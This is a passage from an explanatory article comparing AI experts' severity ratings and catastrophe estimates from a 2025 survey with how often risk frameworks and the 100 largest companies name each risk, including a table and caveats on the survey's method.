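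Public statements are an imperfect guide to what companies do, because a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or publish a good statement about a risk and take no action. Some of MIT's funders were in the sample, although Saeri and colleagues state that none influenced the study.

### Experts' priorities beside the lists

Omitting a minor harm lowers a list's coverage as much as omitting a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 to find out which risks matter most. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's anonymous reasons.

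They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, and false information as the most severe risks up to 2030. The average scores for these five risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The "dangerous capabilities" category also overlaps heavily with "cyberattacks and weapons". For example, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong in either.

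The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe if companies and governments take practical, affordable precautions. The table shows those estimates alongside the shares of frameworks in the MIT repository and of the 100 largest companies that name each risk.

| Risk | Frameworks naming it | Largest companies naming it | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
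| Cyberattacks and weapons | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 4% | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% | 12% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 3% | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 49% | 2% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure | 21% | 0% | 7% |
| Discrimination | 63% | 41% | 5–10% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 26% | 5–10% |

Across the full set of risks, the company study found no clear link between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies named it. The correlation was −0.16, with an uncertainty range of −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

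The product explanation fits several rows. There is a large market for protection against cyberattacks, and both frameworks and companies name these attacks often. Job losses and concentration of power worry academics and experts, but hardly any large company mentions them, and there is little a company could buy to prevent them. Self-protection fits those two rows equally well, because the sample includes the companies most likely to gain power from AI or replace staff with it.

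Other rows do not fit the pattern well. Outside evaluators sell tests for dangerous capabilities, yet only four of the 100 companies named that risk. Five times as many companies named environmental harm as job losses. Many large companies already report their energy use and emissions, so they have the figures and somewhere to publish them. This suggests that measurement and reporting rules explain the difference better than the products on sale do.

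The experts' percentages also need caution. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The lower financial threshold probably helps explain why job losses and environmental harm score so high. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, and people may choose a field because it alarms them.

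The severity ratings may undercount some harms too. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth out of 24 when every expert could choose three main concerns from the whole list, but 20th by severity. Six of the largest 100 companies mentioned it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns the severity scale doesn't fully capture. A harm that leaves millions of people somewhat lonelier is likely to score low on a scale with thresholds for deaths and dollars.
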